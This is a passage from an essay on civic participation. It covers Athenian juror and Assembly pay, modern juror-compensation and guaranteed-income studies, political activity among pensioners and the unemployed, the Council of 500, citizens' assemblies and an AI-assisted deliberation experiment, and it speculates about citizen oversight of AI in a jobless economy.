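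The other satisfaction was deciding what counted as acceptable behaviour. Athenian laws were often vague, and jurors did not have to follow earlier verdicts. In one case, Epicrates fell in love with an enslaved boy and offered to buy freedom for him, his brother and their father. The owner, Athenogenes, persuaded him to buy all three as slaves instead, together with the perfume shop they managed. The contract made Epicrates responsible for the father's debts, which turned out to be large. Epicrates admitted that he had hardly listened when Athenogenes read it to him. The law's wording was simply that voluntary agreements were binding. The jury had to decide whether this should protect a seller who had cheated a foolish buyer, and people could argue about such a case in any barber's shop.

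Modern jurors usually have a narrower task. Lanni cites the Californian jurors who convicted Gary Ewing of stealing three golf clubs. Nobody told them that his earlier crimes meant he would get 25 years to life.

Lanni's explanation fits the way the courts worked, but there is little direct evidence for it. No juror has left an account of why he served, and Philocleon is a comic character whose addiction to the courts is played for laughs. A man also did not know which case he would hear, which makes it less likely that he came because of strong feelings about a particular defendant, though he may have enjoyed judging in general.

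### Getting people to the Assembly

Athens had more trouble filling the Assembly. In a comedy of 425 BCE, Aristophanes mentions citizens who gossip in the marketplace and dodge a rope covered in red dye, which officials used to herd people towards the meeting. Some decisions, such as granting citizenship to a foreigner, required 6,000 votes. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the men in charge of the Assembly tried one method after another to reach the necessary number before the politician Agyrrhius introduced pay for attending.

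Pay seems to have raised attendance. In a comedy from the late 390s, Aristophanes' chorus complains that townsmen used to sit chatting by the garland stalls when the pay was one obol, but now crowd the meeting. Another character arrives too late and gets nothing. If the city did pay only the first 6,000, this encouraged people to come early and limited the bill, but favoured men who lived nearby. The courts had filled their benches in order of arrival in the fifth century, but by then they drew jurors by lot, which was fairer. A man who had walked in from a distant village had the same chance as one who lived nearby, provided he was there when the draw began.

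The best description of how such a payment worked comes from an inscription from Iasos, a Greek city in what is now south-western Turkey. Attalus' *Payment of Ekklesiastikon at Iasos* (2024) translates the damaged text, from the end of the fourth century BCE. On the day of a meeting, officials set out a large jar of water with a hole the size of a bean, at least seven feet above the ground, and let the water run from sunrise. Each official sat beside a sealed box marked with the name of a tribe. A citizen wrote his own name and his father's on a token and handed it to the official for his tribe. The tokens apparently went into the boxes through a slot two fingers long and one wide.

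The jar was probably a timer, and a citizen who came after it had emptied presumably lost his pay. It held about 39 litres, which would have drained in roughly ten minutes through a hole one centimetre across, or in a little over half an hour through a hole half that width. Iasos set aside apparently 180 drachmas a month, enough to pay 360 men three obols each or 1,080 men one obol each. The sealed boxes and written names would have made it harder for an official to pay his friends or keep the pay of people who never came.

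Lanni suggests that the Assembly needed higher pay partly because it was less satisfying than the courts. It rarely reopened the laws on bribery or violence, whereas litigants argued about such things constantly. But the Assembly also decided whether to go to war, which must have mattered more to most people than a lawsuit over a perfume shop. Sing explains the later increases politically. In the 330s and 320s, when Macedon threatened the democracy, Lycurgus and his allies wanted full meetings in the newly enlarged Assembly place to celebrate democracy publicly, and the crowds also brought business to the city. The courts could not offer a similar spectacle, so politicians had no such reason to pay jurors more.

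If Sing is right, the gap in pay is weak evidence of which job citizens preferred. His explanation is most plausible if the city paid more than 6,000 people, at least at principal meetings. The enlarged space could hold about 13,400, and if only the first 6,000 were paid, a higher rate would have given latecomers no reason to fill the rest.

### Does higher jury pay work today?

Modern courts also leave jury pay unchanged for decades. Big Island Now's *Jury compensation in Hawai‘i increased for the first time* (2026) reports that the state raised its daily rate from $30 to $50 after nearly 40 years. US federal jurors had no increase for 28 years before 2018. Sing points out that governments can do this because jury service is compulsory. But most courts excuse people who would suffer serious hardship, so low pay can still affect who serves.

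San Francisco tried to reduce this effect with a programme called Be The Jury. From March 2022 it paid eligible people $100 a day for serving in criminal trials, instead of the usual $15. According to San Francisco Treasurer's *San Francisco’s Be The Jury Program Celebrates Three Years and 4,000 Participants* (2025), a juror's household had to earn less than 80% of the area's median income ($80,700 for a single person). The juror also had to be unemployed or self-employed, or have an employer who would not pay for the whole period of service. More than 4,000 people had taken part by May 2025, when the city had money to continue the programme until the end of that year.

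San Francisco Financial Justice Project's *Be The Jury* (2023) reports that, after one year, 84% of participants said they could not have served without the $100. Participants' median household income was $38,000, compared with $121,826 for the area, and 60% identified as people of colour. The income figure is weak evidence of the payment's effect, because the programme accepted only people with low or moderate incomes. The 84% is more useful, but participants had already told the court that service would cause them hardship, and there was no comparison group who had asked for the money and been refused. The programme very probably brought in people whom San Francisco would otherwise have excused, but its results do not show whether higher pay would make anyone keener to serve.

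California planned a larger test in seven counties. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the pilot raised every juror's pay from $15 to $100 a day, whatever their income, and almost doubled travel payments. But pay still began only on the second day, so anyone the court sent home after one day earned nothing. The state set aside $27 million, then took back the unspent part to help cover a budget shortfall and formally ended the pilot in June 2025. Alameda County Superior Court complained that the pilot had run for less than half its planned length. Hamilton, Novitt and colleagues (2026), in *Juror Compensation Effects on Diversity and Participation*, therefore had only limited data to evaluate.

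Texas provides better evidence on overall numbers. *Increasing the Incentive to Serve* examines four large counties before and after the state raised jurors' pay from as little as $6 a day to $40. More jurors were available afterwards, but the number had already been rising, and the analysis found little sign that the raise made a difference. Inflation did not seem to reduce the response to summonses either, much as falling real pay did not empty the Athenian courts. Earlier reports were more optimistic. In 2005 The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, reported that participation had doubled in El Paso County, Texas, after it began paying $40 in 1999. Before-and-after figures from a single county cannot separate the effect of pay from that of other changes there, so the four-county analysis deserves more weight.

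The Texas and San Francisco results are compatible, because a general pay rise may barely change the total response while a targeted one lets poorer people serve. The Texas analysis recommends more research on pay increases for people with low incomes.

### Giving AI overseers something to decide

Citizens of an AI-run economy would have no wages to lose, so C in the formula would shrink to travel, childcare and the time they would rather spend on something else. Paying overseers would still make sense, especially if some were poorer than others, but it wouldn't explain why anyone would want to spend a day examining an AI system's conduct. People might want to do it if it gave them visible power over something that matters.

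This would affect what officials asked citizens to do. Suppose an AI system decides who receives disability benefits. Citizens on a panel that only checks whether the system followed its written rules have little to express, and software could probably do the checking better. They have a reason to turn up if they hear from a claimant, decide whether the system treated her decently and can order it to pay her. They should also learn afterwards whether she got the money. Smaller panels would give each member a better chance of deciding the result, though they would be easier to bribe than 501 Athenians.

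Nobody has tested this on a population without jobs, and the motive has drawbacks even if it works. It may attract people who enjoy punishing, like Philocleon in *Wasps*, who always votes for the harsher penalty. People may also be content with the feeling of power when they have none. Philocleon's son argues that politicians flatter the jurors and use them as servants. The old man still cannot bear to give up judging, so his son sets up a court at home, promises him his usual fee and lets him try the family dog for stealing a cheese. Philocleon is delighted. He means to convict, but his son leads him to the wrong voting urn, and he acquits the dog by mistake.

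## Political activity among people who do not work

Retirees and the unemployed are two large groups of adults without jobs in modern democracies, and retirees are far more politically active. In the 2024 US presidential election, 74.7% of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?*. In Finland's 2017 municipal elections, turnout was 63% among employed people but only 36% among the unemployed, according to Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen's *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (2024).

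Retired and unemployed people both have free time, which Athens had to pay its jurors for, so time cannot explain the difference in their political activity. Pensioners have a secure income that most other people expect to receive one day. Unemployed people have usually lost income, status and daily social contact at once, and must keep satisfying officials to receive benefits. Citizens of an AI-run economy could end up in either position.

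### How pensioners became powerful

In the early twentieth century, older Americans were among the country's poorest and least influential citizens. Most men worked as long as they could and then depended on relatives or charity, according to a Harvard Magazine article on the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell. Her book *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) attributes much of the change since then to Social Security, the public pension that Congress created in 1935.

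The pension gave people enough money to retire and to spend some of their time and income on politics. It also gave them a common interest, because nearly every retired person came to receive it and Congress set the amount. Organisations could then recruit millions of people who shared that interest. The largest, AARP, began in 1958, attracted members partly by offering them insurance, and told them when Congress was considering changes to their benefits. Politicians now contact older people much more often than younger ones. Campbell describes a cycle in which better pensions made older people more active and their activity protected the pensions.

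Richer people usually take a larger part in politics than poorer people, but among older Americans this reverses when Social Security is at issue. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, those with low and middle incomes are then more likely than the wealthy to vote, give money to campaigns and write to their representatives. Poorer pensioners get a larger share of their income from Social Security, so they have more to lose. If free time or a lifelong habit of voting fully explained older people's political activity, the wealthy would still be more active on this issue.

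Pensioners have sometimes forced Congress to back down. In 1988 it extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to cover more of the cost of serious illness, and charged better-off pensioners an extra tax to pay for it. Pensioners protested so strongly that Congress repealed the law the following year. They were defending their own money, though, and would not necessarily examine a defence contract as closely.

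Many older Americans organised before they had pensions, so pensions cannot be the only cause of this activity. In the mid-1930s, perhaps two million people joined clubs supporting Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor who wanted the government to pay $200 a month to everyone over sixty who stopped working and spent the money within the month. Their campaign put pressure on Congress to pass the Social Security Act.

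The same act funded Old-Age Assistance, a separate programme for older people in poverty. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that the programme led more recipients to vote, including Republicans who opposed President Franklin Roosevelt. As a result, Roosevelt lost votes in Republican-leaning counties. This finding is encouraging for anyone who fears that citizens living on public payments would be too grateful or too frightened to oppose their rulers.

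American pensioners can say that they earned their pensions because they paid contributions while they worked. People in an AI-run economy might never have worked, and would then need another basis for their claim, such as the sense of ownership that Ghanaians feel over their country's oil.

### Does losing a job stop people voting?

Unemployed people vote less than employed people, but much of the gap exists before they lose their jobs. Young people and those with little education are more likely to be out of work and less likely to vote even when they have work. *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024) reports a gap of 25 percentage points in Norway's 2019 local elections. To measure how much of such a gap unemployment causes, researchers compare the same people's voting when they are in and out of work.

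| Place | What happened | Change in turnout, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and the UK | A person became unemployed | −1.5 to −3.0 |
| Northern Italy | A household stopped earning taxable income | −3 |
| Norway | A person was unemployed in the month of the election | +2.1 |
| United States | Employers announced large layoffs in a county | −0.14 across the county |

Grøtting summarises the Swedish and British estimates, which come mostly from young people. INET Oxford's *Doubly disadvantaged* finds that in Britain unemployment has almost no effect on voting after age 35, but that being unemployed early in life lowers turnout even after the person finds another job. The Italian estimate is from *Making Unequal Democracy Work* (Schafer and colleagues, 2021).

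In a master's thesis, Grøtting followed 977,404 people in Norway through the elections of 2015, 2017 and 2019 and found, surprisingly, that they became more likely to vote when they were out of work. This contradicts published research from a neighbouring country, but Grøtting had better data on timing. She used monthly employment records, while earlier researchers had yearly ones, which often cannot show whether someone lost a job before or after election day. Unemployed people may have more reason to vote, since they have time and a direct interest in what the government does about jobs and benefits. In Brazil, workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became more likely to join a political party and run for local office.

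The American figure measures turnout across whole counties, not just among people who lost their jobs. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) uses about 85,000 official layoff notices to compare affected counties with similar ones in the same state. The median case involved only 1.1% of the county's labour force. If each of those workers became three points less likely to vote, turnout among all workers would fall by about 0.03 points, so most of the estimated drop must have come from people who kept their jobs. Republican votes fell and Democratic votes rose, which suggests that news of layoffs discouraged some voters and motivated others.

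Even the largest individual estimate accounts for only a small part of a gap of 25 points or more, so losing work would probably not make turnout collapse by itself. However, the people in these studies still hope to find another job, which may help explain why unemployed people rarely organise as pensioners do. Few people want to build an organisation for a group they intend to leave. Pensioners expect to remain pensioners for life, and most younger people expect to join them.

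In an AI-run economy joblessness would be permanent and nearly universal, so it should carry less shame and give people more reason to organise. The research Grøtting reviews provides weak evidence for this, finding that turnout tends to be higher in places and years with high unemployment. But Marienthal, a village near Vienna, gives reason for caution. Its textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930, and soon about three-quarters of its families depended on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described a research team's study of the village in *Marienthal* (1933). Villagers borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, even though they had more time to read and the library had stopped charging. Many also dropped out of clubs and stopped taking the Social Democratic newspaper.

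Marienthal is one of the few recorded places where most residents were out of work at the same time, and sharing that experience did not keep them politically active. But they were also very poor, and their relief payments were due to run out. Villagers with a guaranteed income might have behaved quite differently.

### Income without conditions

Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* explains two ways benefits could make people more politically active. The money may help poorer people take part, and recipients also learn about government from how it treats them. Experiments in Finland and the United States come close to testing these two effects separately.

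In January 2017 the Finnish government chose 2,000 unemployed people at random and gave them an unconditional €560 a month for two years in place of their basic unemployment benefit. The payment was about the same as the benefit, but they kept it even if they found a job or stopped looking for one. Roughly 173,000 others stayed on the ordinary benefit and risked losing it if they failed to follow an agreed employment plan.

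Hirvonen and colleagues checked official voting records, which covered about a third of the recipients. In the municipal elections that April, turnout was 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients than among people on ordinary benefits, with an uncertainty range of about zero to six points. The difference was 6.5 points among people whose age, education and other characteristics suggested that they voted only occasionally. In this group, it was still about five points in the 2019 national election, after the payments had ended.

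More money alone does not seem to explain the increase. It appeared among recipients who stayed unemployed, whose income had hardly changed, and there was no sign of it among those who found work and received the €560 on top of their wages. The numbers are too small to be sure of that difference. Recipients also reported more trust in parliament and a stronger feeling that they could influence society. Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that removing the conditions raised turnout partly by strengthening both. Knowing that they were in a much-discussed national experiment may also have affected recipients.

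The American trial tested the effect of giving people money without changing how the state treated them. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 adults on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman and colleagues found no effect on voting or other political activity. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between richer and poorer Americans. Recipients' party loyalties, policy opinions and support for democracy also changed little, although some came to see work as more important, including as a condition for receiving government benefits.

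Recipients grew more favourable towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that people in a better mood gave some of the credit to whoever was in office. This matters for oversight because officials in an AI-run economy might be popular for the same reason, with citizens crediting them for machine income that the officials had done nothing to produce.

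The American recipients mostly kept working, putting in about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*. The trial therefore shows how extra money affects people with low wages, but provides little evidence about life without a job. Unlike Social Security, which Congress can cut, the payments came from a charity, so recipients had no reason to vote to protect them. Studies of government payments in Alaska and Brazil have found that they raise turnout. However, Alaskans who received their first monthly oil payment just before an election in the 1970s voted less than those still waiting for theirs.

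Some effects may take a generation to appear. In the mid-1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing part of the profits among all adult members of the tribe, whether or not they worked. Payments averaged about $4,700 a year in 2000 dollars. Researchers were already following local children from Cherokee and other families. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) matched these children and their parents to voting records and compared families that received the money with neighbours who did not.

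The payments did not affect whether parents voted. But children from the poorer families, who were teenagers when the payments began, became 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults. Turnout among children from better-off families did not change. Akee and colleagues suspect that the money helped poorer children finish school on time and develop social skills, and that their parents' voting habits were already set. In *The Two Income-Participation Gaps*, Ojeda (2018) likewise finds that a person's childhood income is linked to political activity independently of their adult income.

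The Cherokee study followed a small number of families in one place, so the wide range of 8 to 20 points is more believable than any single figure within it. The study counted votes only in US elections, so it may have missed parents becoming more active in the tribe's own elected government, which decides how to use the casino's profits.

### Learning politics at work

Jobs may also prepare people for politics in ways that an income cannot replace. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady argued that Americans stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or have never been asked. Taking part requires time, money and what they called civic skills, such as writing a letter, running a meeting or giving a talk. Americans practised these skills at work, in voluntary organisations and at church.

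Workplaces gave people very unequal amounts of this practice. A manager might chair several meetings a week, while a cleaner might not chair any all year. Churches were more equal, because a cleaner could run the building fund as well as anyone. The end of paid work would therefore take the most practice away from the people who already had the most influence, and much less from cleaners.

Colleagues also recruit one another. Uppsala University's *Workplace Networks Open the Door to Political Appointments* (2025) reports that having one more politician among ten colleagues makes a Swede about 12% more likely to stand at the next election. Few people stand, so the absolute effect is small. In a group of 10,000 where 100 people would have stood anyway, 112 would stand. But a democracy needs only a small share of its citizens to stand for office, and most of the candidates in the study stood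 for political parties, which need a source of new candidates.

The evidence that work builds political skills is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. People with responsible jobs may be politically active because they were already confident and well educated before they were hired. *Does Workplace Experience Enhance Political Participation?* (Adman, 2008) tried to deal with this by using Swedish data that followed the same people over time, and found no effect from taking part in decisions at work. *Off to a Bad Start* (Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff, 2017) argues that a job matters most in early adulthood, when people form their political habits. This would explain why unemployment reduces voting among young Britons but hardly affects it among those over 35.

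If they are right, the first people to lose their jobs to AI would be a poor guide to how later generations will behave. A fifty-year-old accountant would retire with thirty years' experience of voting and running meetings, and might become more active with more free time. Any decline in political activity would appear later, among people who had never had a job. The Cherokee results suggest that a secure childhood could offset some of that decline, but those children entered an economy that still had work for them.

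### Organisations for people without employers

Organisations other than workplaces can teach the same skills and issue the same invitations. One recipient in the American cash trial met a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic and was soon going to political events. Clinics and sports clubs could help many people without colleagues meet politically active people, although attendance would be voluntary, unlike at a job. Clubs also tend to attract people who are already sociable.

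Unions could survive the loss of employment if they gave people a reason to stay. In Belgium, unions pay out unemployment benefits, and in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, many workers insure themselves against unemployment through union-linked funds. These arrangements give members a reason to keep in touch after they lose their jobs. Citizens of an AI-run economy could in principle receive their income through similar bodies and elect the people who ran them, though whoever controlled the payments could also use them to punish critics.

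People on benefits have occasionally formed unions. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which George Wiley and others founded in the United States in the 1960s, had more than 20,000 paying members at its height, most of them Black mothers. Local groups went to welfare offices together and won a great deal of money by demanding grants for furniture and winter clothing that the rules allowed but officials seldom mentioned. Members learned to read regulations, argue with officials and speak in public, which are much the same skills that Verba, Schlozman and Brady described.

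The organisation went bankrupt in 1975. It had depended on donations from churches and foundations, and so partly on the earnings of people who worked. It also had trouble keeping members. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two academics who had helped start the movement, write in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that many people stopped coming after New York replaced its special grants with a flat payment in 1968, because local groups could no longer win anything for individual members.

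A universal income in an AI-run economy would probably also be a flat payment. The Finnish results support making it unconditional, but a recipients' union would then have few individual cases to fight. To keep its members, the union would need influence over something else they cared about, such as the size of the payment or their town's budget.

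## Learning public business by taking turns at it

Athens taught ordinary men to run public business mainly by making them do it. The Council of 500 gave them the most thorough training. It took in several hundred new men every year, kept them busy for most of that year and then replaced all its members at once. About half of the citizens who reached thirty probably served on it at some point.

### A councillor's year

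No councillor left an account of his year on the Council, so the historian Josiah Ober, in *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, invents a councillor named Poseidippos. He comes from Prasiai, a farming and fishing village on the east coast with perhaps 180 to 200 citizens. Ober sets the story in 507 BCE, the Council's first year. The detailed rules come from Aristotle's *Constitution of the Athenians*, which describes the Council of the 330s, so a councillor from that decade is easier to follow.

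Prasiai filled three of the 500 seats on the Council. Its tribe, Pandionis, combined eleven districts from the coast, the inland plain and the city. Two of them sent eleven men each, while two of the smallest sent one each. Citizens over thirty who wanted to serve put their names forward, and each district drew lots among its candidates. Districts had once drawn lots for other posts too, but Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* (another title for the same handbook) reports that the districts sold those posts. The city then moved those draws to the tribes and left the districts to draw lots only for the Council and the dockyard guards. The outgoing Council examined the new members, and anyone it rejected could appeal to a court.

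The tribes drew lots for the order in which each tribe's fifty men would serve as the standing committee. During his tribe's turn, Poseidippos ate with the other 49 at public expense in a round building beside the marketplace. The committee called the Council together every day except holidays and the Assembly four times during the turn, and wrote the agenda for both. The day's chairman had to stay in the building with a third of the committee, whom he chose himself. When the Council or the Assembly met, he chose nine men by lot, one from each of the other tribes, and gave them the agenda. They kept order and judged the votes, so the men who had written the agenda did not preside over the debate.

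A man risked prosecution if he asked the Assembly to vote on something the Council had not already considered. One Assembly meeting in four had to cover the grain supply, the defence of the country and whether officials were doing their jobs well. Councillors therefore had to look into these subjects repeatedly, whatever they had known about them before.

Councillors also worked with most of the boards that ran the city. The day after the receivers shared out the state's income, they read the allocation to the Council from a wooden notice-board and asked whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing. Ten councillors checked officials' accounts during the year, and another ten supervised the building of warships. If the ships were not ready in time, the whole Council lost its customary reward. Councillors also inspected the cavalry's horses, branding the unfit ones with a wheel mark, and examined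 disabled citizens who applied for support.

This experience did not make them impartial. The Council once chose the plans for public buildings, but the Athenians gave that job to a jury because they thought the councillors had shown favouritism.

At the end of the year all 500 men left office, and public slaves and secretaries kept the records for their successors. Poseidippos could serve once more in his life, but not in the following year. He would have gone home knowing how the city leased its mines and paid for its ships, and which colleagues he could trust on those subjects.

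### How many citizens served

Since no man could serve more than twice, the Council needed between 250 new members a year (if everyone served twice) and 500 (if nobody did). A man could also be its daily chairman only once in his life. The Athenian year averaged 365 days, counting leap months, so in the long run the Council needed at least 365 new members a year to have a different chairman each day. Hansen (2006), in *Studies in the Population of Aigina, Athens and Eretria*, also argues from the chairman rule and estimates that about 400 new men and 100 returning ones served each year.

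The share of citizens who ever served on the council is the number of new councillors each year divided by the number of men who reached thirty each year. Hansen assumes a life expectancy at birth of 25 years and population growth of 0.5% a year. If Athens had 30,000 adult male citizens, about 1,000 young men joined them each year at eighteen, and his survival rates imply that about 810 of these lived to thirty. If it had 21,000, about 700 joined each year and about 570 of them lived to thirty.

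| New councillors a year | Share who ever served, if 30,000 citizens | Share who ever served, if 21,000 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (everyone serves twice) | 31% | 44% |
| 400 (Hansen's estimate) | 49% | 70% |
| 500 (nobody serves twice) | 62% | 88% |

These percentages assume that the population was fairly steady and that Athens filled every seat and enforced its limits. Surviving lists of councillors suggest that it did fill the seats.

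The figures for 21,000 citizens are hard to believe. Hansen found the approximate ages of 38 councillors, and half of them were forty or older when they first served. With 21,000 citizens, only about 450 men would have turned forty each year, so nearly all of them would have had to serve, including the poor and the unwilling. Yet rich families held more than their share of the seats, and Athenian sources mention men competing for a place. Athens had also sent perhaps 5,000 citizens to settle overseas between 365 and 351. Hansen therefore prefers a total of about 30,000, which makes one half the best estimate.

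If 400 new councillors joined each year, about nine in ten of them would have been chairman at some point. So nearly half of all citizens who reached thirty would have spent a day as chairman, holding the state seal and the treasury keys.

### Ober's theory of shared knowledge

In *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), Ober argues that Athens outdid its rivals because its institutions made good use of what its citizens knew. A city expecting an attack by sea needs people who understand strategy, shipbuilding and public finance, and someone who knows how many rowers it can find. No one person is likely to know all this, and next year the city may face a flood, which requires different knowledge. Ober thinks Athens was unusually good at bringing such scattered knowledge together, which he calls aggregation. He also credits alignment, where people could act together because each knew what the others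 knew, and codification, where they wrote down rules that others could use.

He uses an imaginary councillor, Poseidippos, to show how aggregation might have worked. Poseidippos arrives knowing the two other men from Prasiai but none of the other 47 in his tribe's group. In a village where everyone's friends are also friends with each other, news spreads quickly but seldom reaches outsiders. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that information travels between such groups through "weak ties", friendships between people who have no other friends in common. Poseidippos has a reason to form such ties because he cannot offer his daughters large dowries and hopes a good reputation will help them marry well. He learns about pottery from the city men and about olives from the inland farmers, and tells them what he knows in return. Others see how useful this makes him and do the same.

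By the end of the year, the councillors also knew whom to ask about what. Ober considers this essential, since amateurs can make a sensible decision about ships without understanding shipbuilding if they can recognise the people who do. And because all the councillors left at once, no group of long-serving members could control the agenda.

Seeing each other helped Athenian citizens align with one another. David Runciman, in the London Review of Books' *Democracy and Knowledge* (2009), writes that Athenians designed public buildings so that people could watch one another's reactions, whereas modern jurors all face the front.

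Ober cites Claire Taylor's study of about 2,200 politically active Athenians as evidence that political experience spread. In the fifth century, 19% of them were wealthy and 58% came from districts near the city. In the fourth century, those shares were 11% and 31%. Ober says only that this is consistent with his theory. The figures can't support a stronger claim, because many more lists of ordinary councillors survive from the fourth century, and this alone would make the known participants look poorer and more rural.

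His larger claim, that democracy caused Athens's success, is much less secure. Shalizi, in *Liberty was Born from Endless Meetings* (2010), finds Ober convincing about how the institutions worked but sees no proof that they made the city prosper. Athens also had silver, a good position for trade and an established role as a meeting place for merchants, so it might have been rich enough to afford an inefficient government. Ober replies that the Athenians voted to spend their silver on warships instead of sharing it out, but Runciman points out that they faced a threat from Persia. Shalizi would want to compare Athens with other Greek cities, and with Athens itself after the democracy ended.

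Such comparisons would have to allow for survivorship bias. Ober measures a city's fame partly by how often surviving Greek texts mention it, and Athenians or long-term residents of Athens wrote many of those texts. A city that governed itself the same way and failed would have left much less evidence. Ober also suggests that the danger of destruction encouraged cities to adopt good institutions. He estimates that between 12% and 33% of Greek cities were destroyed between 800 and 300 BCE. Even a third over 500 years is fewer than one city in a thousand each year, which Shalizi thinks is far too few to have shaped complicated institutions.

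Another objection is that a few experienced men may have done most of the talking. According to Equality by Lot's *Rethinking Athenian Democracy* (2015), Daniela Cammack speculates in her thesis that the Council worked much like the Assembly, where a few semi-professional politicians spoke and the rest listened and voted. She spends only a paragraph on this, and there is little ancient evidence either way. She may be right about the full meetings, but it is harder to imagine most members staying silent in a group of fifty that ate together and had to provide a new chairman every day.

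The Council may also have built on skills its members already had. In a book that Pollaert reviews in *The people who count*, Paulin Ismard and Arnaud Macé argue that ordinary Greeks were used to sharing out booty, pairing wrestlers and sorting mixed crowds into equal groups. They think this practical arithmetic explains how the Athenians could reorganise their whole city into ten mixed tribes so quickly.

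Runciman's main doubt is about size. He thinks the Athenian system suits tens of thousands of citizens, not tens of millions, and that amateurs in a modern parliament would be "eaten alive by the professionals". About 4.5 million Americans turn thirty each year. For half of them to serve as Athenians did, the United States would need more than 5,000 councils of 500 members each. It could perhaps find enough towns, hospitals and public agencies for the councils to supervise, and so provide the training on a large scale. But hardly any members would ever set the national agenda, as Poseidippos did.

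### Citizens' assemblies and East Belgium

Modern governments have revived selection by lot, mainly for temporary bodies that give advice. In a citizens' assembly, typically a few dozen to a couple of hundred people study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 79,000 people, also has a permanent council chosen by lot, which its parliament created in February 2019. The council has 24 members and replaces eight of them every six months (Chwalisz 2019, *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*). It has its own budget and staff and meets about once a month, according to *Creatively searching for solutions*, an interview about the scheme.

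Any citizen can suggest a topic. The council chooses one, decides the make-up of a citizens' assembly to study it and sets a timetable. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that an official, the permanent secretary, then gives the assembly its information, invites the experts and picks the moderator. Its members discuss their recommendations with politicians in a joint committee, which the political scientist Christoph Niessen sees as a direct link to parliament's work. Neither parliament nor the minister has to follow the advice, but the council checks what they do with it.

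The East Belgian council controls an agenda, as the Council of 500 did, but for another advisory body. It also trains far fewer people, and less thoroughly. A member attends about 18 meetings in eighteen months, compared with 275 or more in one year for an Athenian councillor. Sixteen new members join each year in a region where about 1,000 people turn thirty, so fewer than 2% of residents will ever serve. The assemblies reach more people, but *The Ostbelgien Model* counts only six assemblies in the first five years.

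Most people turn down the invitation. An older summary, also called *The Ostbelgien Model*, reports that just over 9% of those invited in East Belgium were willing to take part. In the UK, organisers of a 2020 national climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households and received 1,748 positive replies, or about 6%. Organisers usually draw a second lot among the volunteers to match the population's mix of ages, sexes and education. But volunteers are probably more interested in politics, or have more free time, than their neighbours, and the second draw can't fully correct for that.

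If 9% of people accepted each invitation, and each decision were independent of earlier ones, a country would have to invite everyone about eight times for half of them to accept at least once. In practice, many people would refuse every time. Athens also relied on volunteers, but they could expect pay, company and some real authority.

People who take part generally learn about the subject. The political scientist James Fishkin has run many "deliberative polls", which test a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue with experts, and participants usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards. Some of this knowledge can also reach people who don't take part. In Oregon, small panels of voters have studied ballot measures and written a page about each for the official voters' pamphlet, and studies have found that people who read these pages knew more about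 the measures. However, these tests cover one issue over a short period, so they are weak evidence that a panel could supervise a government department.

Politicians have treated advice from citizens' assemblies very differently. Ireland held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after an assembly recommended changing the constitution, and 66% voted for the change. In British Columbia, 58% of voters supported the new electoral system that an assembly had designed, but the government had required 60%. France's climate convention produced 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A later French convention favoured legalising assisted dying, and in May 2025 the National Assembly voted for a bill to allow it.

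East Belgium's first assembly made 14 recommendations about the care of older and sick people. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* cites a public report on what happened to the recommendations from the 2019 to 2024 parliament, and notes that Aachen, Brussels, Lüneburg and Paris have adopted versions of the model. Regular reports make it harder for ministers to drop a proposal quietly. But a high adoption rate would not prove that citizens had much influence, because the easiest proposals for ministers to accept are those they already meant to carry out.

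### Deliberation with AI

Good moderators are scarce, and a discussion among thousands of people produces more text than anyone can read. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that does part of a moderator's job. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can produce agreement.

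The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the UK. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements that the group might support. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election. Members then criticised the leading statements, and the system produced revised ones for them to choose from.

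Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The result held when the researchers repeated the process with about 200 people recruited to resemble the UK population. But the AI's lead was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. People may also agree on a statement partly because it avoids the hard part of the question.

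The Habermas Machine also leaves out most of what Ober thinks councillors gained from one another. Its users sent their opinions to a computer and did not need to meet. They could find a statement most of them liked without learning whom to trust or how to work together on the next problem.

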